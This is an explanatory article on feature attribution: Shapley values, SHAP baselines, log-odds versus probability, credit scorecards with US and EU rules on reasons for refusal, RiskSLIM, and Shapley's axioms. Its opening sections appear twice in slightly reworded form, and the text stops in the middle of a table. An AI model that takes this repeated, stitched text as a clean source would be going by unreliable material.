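# Feature attribution explanations: Shapley values, SHAP, saliency maps and TCAV

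## What a feature attribution is

Feature attribution is a family of methods that explain a single output of a predictive model by giving each input a signed number. In most methods, these numbers add up to the difference between that output and a baseline, such as the model's average output. People apply these methods to credit scores, medical images, text and weather forecasts, mostly because the models are too large for anyone to understand by reading their parameters. The most studied approach uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game, and its version for prediction models is called SHAP. Methods for images usually start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes, and display the result as a saliency map. A related technique, TCAV, measures how strongly a model's output responds to a human concept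 such as stripes, rather than dividing the output among the inputs.

### The additive form

Here, a model is a function f that turns a list of inputs into one number. Each input, such as an income, a pixel or a word, is called a feature. The output for a particular list x is the prediction, f(x). If a model returns several numbers, such as one for each kind of animal it can recognize in a photograph, an attribution explains one of them at a time.

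Suppose a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default with probability 0.30, while its average prediction over past applicants is 0.10. An attribution has to account for the 0.20 in between. It might give +0.15 to two missed payments, +0.08 to a high level of debt and −0.03 to ten years in the same job:

0.10 + 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.30

The past applicants are the baseline, the input or set of inputs that the method compares this applicant with. Their average prediction, 0.10, is the base value. The three signed numbers are the contributions, or attributions, of the three features. Completeness, also called "efficiency" or "local accuracy", is the property that the base value plus all the contributions equals the prediction.

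Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, wrote the general form as

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Here g is the explanation model, a simple stand-in for f that holds for this one applicant. The letter z is a list of switches, one per feature: zᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent. The term φ₀ (phi-zero) is the base value, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and Σᵢ means the sum over all the features. The model g returns 0.30 when every switch is on and 0.10 when every switch is off. Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier, seemingly different explanation methods all fit this formula and differ only in how they calculate the φᵢ.

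Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but only loosely constrains g when some switches are on and others are off. With the switch for the ten years in one job off, g returns 0.33, which may differ greatly from f's prediction for the same applicant without the job history. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this difference with a model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value gives each feature ½, since neither has any effect without the other. With one switch off, g therefore returns ½, while the model returns 1 × 0 = 0.

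The contributions in this example depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the base value is still 0 and the prediction is still 1, but the contributions become 0 and 1 because only the second input differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct for their own baselines, so someone who receives the contributions without the baseline can't tell which comparison they describe.

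Common baselines include a row of zeros, the average value of each feature, a sample of the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy of the image. The base value is the model's output for the baseline, or the average of its outputs if the baseline is a set of inputs, as in the loan example.

### Probability or log-odds

Many models that predict a yes-or-no event have two natural outputs, the probability p and the log-odds. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity and equals 0 when p is one half. A feature's contribution depends on which of these outputs the method divides among the features.

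If a model starts at log-odds of −2 (a probability of 0.119) and two features each add 1 to the log-odds, the first feature added raises the probability to 0.269 and the second raises it to 0.500. The features contribute equally in log-odds, but the steps in probability are 0.150 and 0.231, and whichever feature is added second gets the larger one. A method that works in probability therefore needs a rule for handling order, even for a model this simple. The Shapley value is one such rule, which averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

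The curve that converts log-odds to probability is steepest in the middle and flattens at the ends, so strong evidence can barely change a probability that is already near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a medical triage note with two redundant warning flags. Deleting one flag lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Starting from even odds, the same fall of 1.7 in log-odds would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.15. The paper therefore computes its attributions in log-odds.

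## What a feature attribution is

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a predictive model. An attribution method gives each input a signed number, and in most methods these numbers add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the model's average output. People apply these methods to credit scores, medical images, text and weather forecasts, mostly because the models are too large to understand by reading their parameters. The most studied approach uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. The version for prediction models is called SHAP. Many methods for images start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes, and display the result as a saliency map. A related technique, TCAV, measures how strongly a model's output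 responds to a human concept, such as stripes, rather than dividing the output among the inputs.

### The additive form

Here, a model is a function f that turns a list of inputs into one number. Each input, such as an income, a pixel or a word, is called a feature. The number that f returns for a particular list x is the prediction, f(x). If a model returns several numbers, such as one for each kind of animal a photograph might show, an attribution explains one of them at a time.

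Suppose a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default with probability 0.30, while its average prediction over past applicants is 0.10. An attribution has to account for the 0.20 in between. It might give +0.15 to two missed payments, +0.08 to a high level of debt and −0.03 to ten years in the same job:

0.10 + 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.30

The past applicants are the baseline, the input or inputs that the method compares this applicant with. Their average prediction, 0.10, is the base value. The three signed numbers are the features' contributions, or attributions. Completeness, also called "efficiency" or "local accuracy", means that the base value plus all the contributions equals the prediction.

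Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, wrote the general form as

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Here g is the explanation model, a simple stand-in for f that holds for this one applicant. z is a list of switches, one per feature, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. φ₀ (phi) is the base value, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and Σᵢ means summing over all the features. g returns 0.30 with every switch on and 0.10 with every switch off. Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier, seemingly different explanation methods all fit this formula.

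Completeness fixes the total of the attributions, but it doesn't require g to match f when only some switches are on. With the switch for the ten years in one job off, g returns 0.33, but f may return something else for the same applicant without the job history. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). The Shapley value gives each feature ½, since neither has any effect without the other. With one switch off, g therefore returns ½, while the model returns 1 × 0 = 0.

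The contributions also depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline in the same example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the base value is still 0 and the prediction is still 1, but the contributions become 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct, but they come from different comparisons, and a reader who isn't given the baseline can't tell which comparison was made.

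Common baselines include a row of zeros, the average value of each feature, a sample of the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy of the image. The base value is the model's output for the baseline input, or its average output if the baseline is a set of inputs, as in the loan example.

### Probability or log-odds

Many models that predict a yes-or-no event can output either the probability p or the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit and equals 0 when p is one half. Each feature's contribution depends on which of these outputs the attribution method divides among the features.

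If a model's output starts at log-odds of −2, a probability of 0.119, and two features each add 1 to the log-odds, the first feature added raises the probability to 0.269 and the second raises it to 0.500. The features contribute equally in log-odds, but the steps in probability are 0.150 and 0.231, and only the order determines which feature gets the larger one. A method that attributes changes in probability therefore needs a rule about order even for a model this simple. The Shapley value averages over all the orders.

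The curve that converts log-odds to probability is steepest in the middle and flattens at the ends, so strong evidence may barely change a probability that is already near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a medical triage note with two redundant warning flags. Deleting one flag lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Starting from even odds, the same drop of 1.7 would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.15. The paper computes attributions in log-odds because attributions in probability would make the flag look trivial.

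Others prefer probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) favours it because equal changes in log-odds do not make equal changes in probability, and an explanation in log-odds hides this. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compared the two scales for one model and got different rankings of the important features. Log-odds seem better for someone checking how a model combines its evidence, while a patient or a loan applicant will find a probability easier to understand.

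The base value also depends on the scale. The log-odds of an average default probability need not equal the average log-odds, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. For example, two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4 have average log-odds of 2. Their probabilities are 0.500 and 0.982, which average 0.741, and the log-odds of 0.741 are 1.05. So converting the base value of 0.10 in the loan example to log-odds may not give the average log-odds of the past applicants. The contributions also have no fixed conversion between the two scales.

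### One prediction, or the whole model

The loan example is a local explanation because it concerns one applicant. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Analysts often build one from many local attributions by averaging the absolute values of each feature's contributions. Suppose payment history contributes +0.15 for one applicant and −0.05 for another. The average absolute value is 0.10, which shows that payment history affects this model's output but not that it counted against one applicant and in favour of the other.

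In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that people can understand directly from explanations produced after training. People can understand a short decision tree, a linear regression or a credit scorecard directly because its rules, weights or points are visible. A large neural network is not readable in this way, so an analyst has to apply a further method to the trained model. Higgs and colleagues use "interpretability" for how directly a person can understand a model and "explainability" for what a later method can recover, though they acknowledge that many writers use the words interchangeably.

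Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Any explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model, and it can be wrong about the original. Faithfulness is the usual word for how closely an explanation matches what the model does. An attribution can satisfy completeness without being faithful, as the multiplication example showed.

### Contribution, sensitivity and cause

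A contribution is easy to confuse with a sensitivity, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains that the two have different units. For example, if the output is a probability and the feature is income in pounds, a sensitivity is measured in probability per pound and a contribution in probability.

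A feature's contribution and its gradient can also differ greatly in size. Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1. Since x is the only feature, its contribution at x = 1, against a baseline of x = 0, is the whole rise of 0.993. The gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out, so someone who looked at the gradient alone would conclude that the feature hardly matters. Conversely, a feature at its baseline value has a contribution of zero, however sharply the output would react to a change in it.

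So a contribution of +0.15 from two missed payments does not measure how the prediction would change if a missed payment were added or removed. Sarpong and Commey found researchers making this mistake in published applied work, where they took φᵢ to be the change in the prediction for each extra unit of feature i. They also found researchers who read contributions as facts about the phenomenon behind the data, which is much less justified.

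*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, shows how interpreting a predictive model causally can lead to wrong conclusions. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model on eight features to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew every true effect. The model predicted higher renewal for customers who reported more bugs, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one had a negative effect. Customers who need the product more are more likely to renew, but they also use it more, so they encounter and report more bugs. The model had no feature for need, so bug reports served as a proxy for it. The model also predicted lower renewal for customers with larger discounts, although discounts slightly raised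 renewal in the simulation, because the sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who were likely to leave.

The model can still be a good predictor. Frequent bug reporters really were more likely to renew, so the pattern is useful to a finance department forecasting revenue. But a manager who introduced bugs wouldn't keep more customers by doing so. The simulation can't show how often this problem occurs in real data, but it suggests when the problem is less likely. The one effect the model clearly captured well was that of the regional economy, which varied independently of the other features and of the customers' hidden need.

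Attributions can also mislead when no columns are missing. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. The reading equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some random noise. Breakfast has no influence on diabetes here, and the data include both relevant inputs, yet high carbohydrate intake gets a negative contribution to the predicted chance of diabetes.

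Without noise, a diabetic who ate nothing has a reading of 125, and so does a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. A high reading is therefore weaker evidence of diabetes if the patient ate a large breakfast. The negative sign correctly describes how a good prediction uses breakfast, but it would be absurd to treat it as dietary advice. Martin and Haufe draw a harsher conclusion, that ordinary Shapley values are unsuitable even for examining a model, because an analyst cannot tell from data alone whether a negative sign reflects protection or this kind of explaining away. Their alternative gives breakfast no importance, but it requires a diagram of what causes what, which has to come from outside the data.

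Conversely, an intervention on a feature can have a real effect even when the feature receives little predictive importance, as *CAS* (2026), a proposal for a causal attribution score, observes. High accuracy doesn't prevent such mismatches. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables and known equations, and used the equations to derive the correct sensitivities and attributions. The network's forecasts were almost perfect on held-out data, but its attributions could still be furthest from the physical ones where it forecast best.

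### The five choices behind an attribution

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices. The value function defines the model's output when only some of the features are present, and therefore what "absent" means. The reference is the baseline, the input or set of inputs that the method compares with the input being explained. The path is the route from the baseline to that input along which some methods sum gradients. The perturbation distribution is the collection of altered inputs on which a method tests the model, as LIME does when it fits a simple linear model around one prediction. For methods that pass the output back through a neural network layer by layer, the conservation rule specifies which quantity must keep the same total from layer to layer.

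No method needs all five. SHAP needs a value function and a reference, while Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, needs a reference and a path. The output scale is part of f itself, so Sarpong and Commey leave it off the list and include it in the first item of a separate checklist for authors. They argue that a disagreement between two methods about a prediction is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

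## A credit scorecard and its reasons for refusal

A credit scorecard is a table that assigns points to a few facts about an applicant, such as the length of their credit history. The applicant's score is the sum of these points, so the scorecard is a linear scoring model with one term for each feature. Linear models are the easiest kind to explain because they already have the additive form that an attribution method would otherwise have to impose. But people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about why an applicant was refused.

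### Building the scorecard

The lender starts with records of past borrowers who repaid or defaulted, and divides each feature into ranges called bins. Credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's credit limit in use, might have the bins "under 30%", "30–69%" and "70% or more". Bins let the points change by different amounts along the range, which a single weight on the raw percentage wouldn't allow.

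Each bin becomes a column that holds 1 for the borrowers in that bin and 0 for everyone else. A logistic regression then fits a weight to each column:

log-odds of repayment = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the columns, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant called the intercept. Fitting the regression finds the weights that make the recorded repayments and defaults most probable. The regression models the probability of repayment rather than default, so a higher score is better.

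Many lenders instead use one column per feature and fill it with each bin's "weight of evidence". They calculate this by dividing the share of all repayers who fall in the bin by the share of all defaulters who do, then taking the natural logarithm of the result. A bin with 20% of the repayers and 40% of the defaulters gets ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69.

Log-odds are awkward to work with, so the lender converts them to points:

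score = offset + factor × log-odds

To set the factor, the lender decides how many points should double the odds of repayment. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the log-odds, so the factor is that number of points divided by ln 2. For 20 points, the factor is 20/ln 2 = 28.85. The offset matches one score to chosen odds. If 105 points should mean odds of 10 to 1, the offset is 105 − 28.85 × ln 10 = 38.6. A score of 125 then means odds of 20 to 1, and 145 means 40 to 1. Finally, the lender multiplies the weights by the factor, spreads the intercept and the offset across the features, and rounds the resulting points.

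The result might look like this invented scorecard, which has a pass mark of 105:

| Feature | Bin | Share of past applicants | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | under 30% | 60% | 60 |
| | 30–69% | 30% | 50 |
| | 70% or more | 10% | 40 |
| Length of history | under 2 years | 25% | 20 |
| | 2–7 years | 35% | 30 |
| | 8–19 years | 30% | 40 |
| | 20 years or more | 10% | 75 |
| Recent inquiries | none | 60% | 40 |
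| | 1–2 | 20% | 30 |
| | 3 or more | 20% | 25 |

An inquiry is a request by a lender to see someone's credit file, usually because the person has applied for credit.

### The contribution of a feature in a linear model

The output of a linear model is f(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. If μⱼ is the average of feature j over the past applicants, the average output is b + Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ. Subtracting the second from the first removes b and leaves

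f(x) − average output = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

The contribution of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and the base value is b + Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ. If the method fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, switching feature j from its average to its actual value changes the output by the same amount no matter which other features are present, so this contribution is also the feature's Shapley value.

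Lundberg and Lee state this result as a corollary, but they print the base value as b alone, which is right only if Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ is zero, as it is when every feature has an average of zero. For example, suppose f(x) = 2 + 3x, the average x is 4, and an applicant's x is 5. The prediction is 17 and the contribution is 3 × (5 − 4) = 3. Adding the contribution to b gives 5, but adding it to the correct base value, 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, gives 17. This seems to be a slip, because elsewhere they define the base value as the expected output, which is 14 here.

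In a scorecard, a feature's contribution is its points minus the average points for that feature. The average for utilisation, for example, is 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 55. If we reset some features to their average points, the base value plus the remaining contributions still equals the model's score, which was not true of the multiplication example in the previous section.

### One refusal, several main reasons

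Suppose an applicant uses 82% of her credit limit, has a five-year credit history and has four recent inquiries. She gets 40 + 30 + 25 = 95 points, which is 10 below the pass mark. Her odds of repayment are about 7 to 1, a 12% chance of default.

| Feature | Her points | Average | Difference | Maximum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40 | 55 | −15 | 60 | −20 |
| Length of history | 30 | 35 | −5 | 75 | −45 |
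| Recent inquiries | 25 | 35 | −10 | 40 | −15 |
| Total | 95 | 125 | −30 | 175 | −80 |

Utilisation is the main reason for her refusal when the differences are measured from the average, and length of history comes last. When they are measured from the maximum, length of history comes first by a wide margin. Both sets of differences satisfy completeness, since 125 − 30 and 175 − 80 both equal 95.

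The maximum is a poor baseline here. Nine applicants in ten have less than 20 years of history and so lose at least 35 points on that feature, while nobody can lose more than 20 on utilisation or 15 on inquiries. A lender that measured from the maximum would therefore give length of history as the main reason to every refused applicant in that group, whatever else was in their files.

Comparing the raw points would be even worse. Her lowest points are the 25 for inquiries, but the lender could add 10 points to every inquiry bin and take 10 from every utilisation bin without changing anyone's score. Her lowest would then be the 30 for utilisation, tied with length of history. Differences from an average would stay the same, because the average moves with the points.

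### What US law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The part on refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, covers credit scoring.

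The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can pick the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, as in the table above, or below the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either. Measuring from the maximum would be hard to defend on this scorecard because it ranks the reasons so differently.

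Even the two approved methods can give different reasons. Suppose applicants who barely passed averaged 46 points for utilisation, 28 for length of history and 33 for inquiries, a total of 107. Compared with this group, the refused applicant scored 6 points lower on utilisation, 2 higher on history and 8 lower on inquiries. The main reason for her refusal is now inquiries, and her length of history isn't a reason at all. This comparison seems closer to what she wants to know, since it is with people who barely passed, while the average of all applicants includes many who passed easily.

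She would have no way of knowing which comparison the lender had made. The CFPB does not require a lender to explain how or why a feature counted against someone, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It doesn't have to include any numbers either. Under the CFPB's commentary, however, the reasons must describe features that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because its connection with creditworthiness looks odd. The CFPB also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

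In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusal. It also warned that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender using AI could not choose from the checklist in the agency's sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate.

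The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The circulars were interpretations, and the duty to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its commentary, which the withdrawal did not change. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the main changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination and special credit programmes rather than the notice of reasons.

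Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant could find a wrong entry in that data, but she couldn't learn from it which entry lost her the most points.

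### What EU law requires

European law approaches the question through data protection. The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ordered the company to explain the assessment properly, and the dispute over how to enforce that order reached the EU's highest court.

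An expert appointed in Vienna thought that CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different people get the same value, which amounts to the scorecard and her row of points. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of a decision based solely on automated processing, but that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise form that lets the person understand which of their data it used, even if the model is complex.

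The judges suggested that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, needs no baseline. The refused applicant in the example is 10 points short, so she would pass if she reduced her utilisation from 82% to 69% or had three more years of credit history. Going from four inquiries to two would gain her only 5 points, but having none would gain 15. This information is more useful to her than any of the rankings above, though it depends on the lender keeping the same scorecard and pass mark.

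Companies often object that their scoring method is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that they must then show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian law did.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization that used the system for an explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

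It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the delay for Annex III systems runs to 2 December 2027 and covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while dates that the amendments don't address stay the same. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

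The answer may not matter much for credit, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR covers many automated refusals, and a new consumer credit law will cover more. Member states must apply that law, the European Union's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023), from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Article 18(8), which the legal database Lawplayer reproduces, applies when a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then demand human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and its logic, and can also give their own view and ask for a review of the decision. The wording doesn't limit the right to decisions that a machine made alone, so it is broader than the right in the GDPR case.

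None of these European rules specifies a baseline or an attribution method. A lender could comply by describing the features it uses and the changes that would have altered the result, without calculating any feature's contribution.

### Scores with small whole numbers

The scorecard above came from a regression whose weights the lender rounded at the end. Rounding to the nearest point does little harm when scores run into the hundreds, but doctors and others who add up scores by hand want much smaller numbers. At that scale, rounding can turn weights of 0.4 and 0.6 into 0 and 1, which removes one feature and increases the other's weight by two-thirds.

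Ustun and Rudin developed RiskSLIM, described in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2019), to search for whole numbers directly. It looks for the points λ that give the lowest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(λ·xᵢ))) + C × (number of features used)

The first part is the usual logistic regression loss, averaged over n cases, where yᵢ is +1 if the event happened to case i and −1 if it didn't, and λ·xᵢ is that case's total, including a constant. The second part adds a penalty C for every feature with a non-zero weight. The points must be small whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5. RiskSLIM can also bound how far its solution is from the best possible one, which rounding can't do.

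Struck, Ustun and colleagues used it to build a score called 2HELPS2B, which they published in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017). It estimates the risk of a seizure in hospital patients whose brain activity doctors are monitoring with an electroencephalogram (EEG):

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
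| Isolated epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Certain one-sided or independent two-sided patterns | 1 |
| Patterns with added fast, rhythmic or sharp activity | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The log-odds are the total minus 3, so every point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The score had an area under the curve of 0.819, so a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure would score higher than one who didn't about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 2.7 percentage points on average. These results are good for a sum that a doctor can do mentally, but we can't infer from them how well similar scores would work for loans.

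RiskSLIM can be slow when there are many features. FasterRisk, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues introduced in *FasterRisk: Fast and Accurate Interpretable Risk Scores* (2022), first finds a good model with a few unrounded weights, then swaps features to collect other models that fit almost as well. It multiplies each model's weights by several scale factors before rounding, which can preserve their proportions better. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would round to 0 and 1, but multiplying them by 5 gives 2 and 3. The user gets a set of scores to choose from, usually within minutes. Zhu, Tian and colleagues extended the method to intensive care in *Fast and interpretable mortality risk scores for critical care patients* (2025). Their scores predicted deaths in hospital better than the established scores OASIS and SAPS II, and about as well as APACHE IV, with at most a third as many parameters.

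### Readable models or explained black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use models like these for important decisions instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, 2019). If an explanation matched a black box in every case, she says, it would be equivalent to the black box and nobody would need the original. So an explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

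This argument works best against explanations that are simplified models, such as a short list of rules that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A Shapley attribution isn't wrong in that sense because it satisfies completeness, but it can still be unfaithful.

Rudin's other main claim is that readable models lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful columns, as credit files do. Some of the evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to build a black box for loan data and explain it. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that the methods they tried differed by less than 1% in accuracy. Their team submitted a readable model instead of a black box. That is one dataset, and a lender with millions of customers might find a gap that matters to its profits. Rudin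 also makes a weaker proposal that allows for such gaps, which is that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. This seems hard to object to, because it would settle the question case by case.

Lipton raises a different objection in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that a readable formula can still be hard to interpret. The weight of each feature in a linear model depends on which other features the model includes. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight of vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age or a weak immune system.

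Contributions are especially hard to interpret when features are correlated. Suppose a lender measures the unused share of an applicant's credit limit twice, once over all cards and once on the main card, and every past borrower had only one card. The two columns are then identical, so weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 all give the same predictions. For an applicant who is one unit below average on both, the contributions are −2 and 0, −1 and −1, or −5 and +3. With the last pair of weights, a low unused share on the main card appears to count in her favour.

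Methods such as RiskSLIM would normally keep just one of the two columns, because they penalize each extra feature. That makes the table easier to read, but the choice of column is arbitrary, and so is the name of the reason given to the applicant. Black boxes have the same problem with correlated features, so this isn't a reason to prefer them. When giving reasons for refusal, a lender can avoid most of the problem by reporting the two columns as one item, such as "card balances", since their joint contribution is −2 in all three versions.

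## Two symptoms and one sickness score: the Shapley value

Each feature in a scorecard adds its points regardless of the other features. In most other models, a feature's effect depends on which other features are present, so its contribution is harder to define. Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with an invented model that gives patients a sickness score. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither.

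Suppose a patient has both symptoms and a score of 2. Measuring the effect of removing or adding each symptom on its own doesn't give contributions that add up to this score. If we remove the fever, her score rises to 5, so the fever seems to have contributed −3. The same test gives −3 for the cough, for a total of −6. If we instead start with a healthy patient and add either symptom alone, it contributes +5, so the two contributions total 10.

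### Averaging over the orders

The fever adds 5 to the score if it comes before the cough and subtracts 3 if it comes after. We can add the symptoms in both possible orders and average the results:

| Order | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 2 |

In each order, the steps take the score from 0 to 2, so they add up to 2, and so do their averages. These averages are the Shapley values, +1 for each symptom.

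For a model with n features, let v(S) be the value function's result for a coalition S, the set of features that are present. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, the change in the output when i joins. The first bracket is the weight of that change. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders of the features. The features in S can come before i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining features can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So the weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

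Each coalition size has the same total weight, 1/n. With ten features, joining the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10. The 126 coalitions of four other features share another 1/10, so each has a weight of 1/1,260. With 30 features, each feature can join over half a billion coalitions, so software usually estimates the sum or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

Lundberg and Lee also give an example about money. Three men answer some questions, and the group earns a dollar for each question that its best member got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second man and $1 if he joins after him. Each happens in half of the orders, so his share is $3. The second man adds $4 if he joins before the first man and nothing if he joins after him, so his share is $2. The third man never adds anything, so his share is zero. Dividing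 the $5 directly gives the same shares. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they split it equally, and the first man gets the fifth dollar because only he could have earned it.

### Shapley's axioms

Shapley derived this rule in 1953 from axioms, which are conditions that a rule for dividing the total should satisfy. Textbooks usually list four. For each one, there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three:

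| Axiom | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this axiom | Its shares for the three men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the total | Pay each man what the group would lose without him | $1, $0, $0 |
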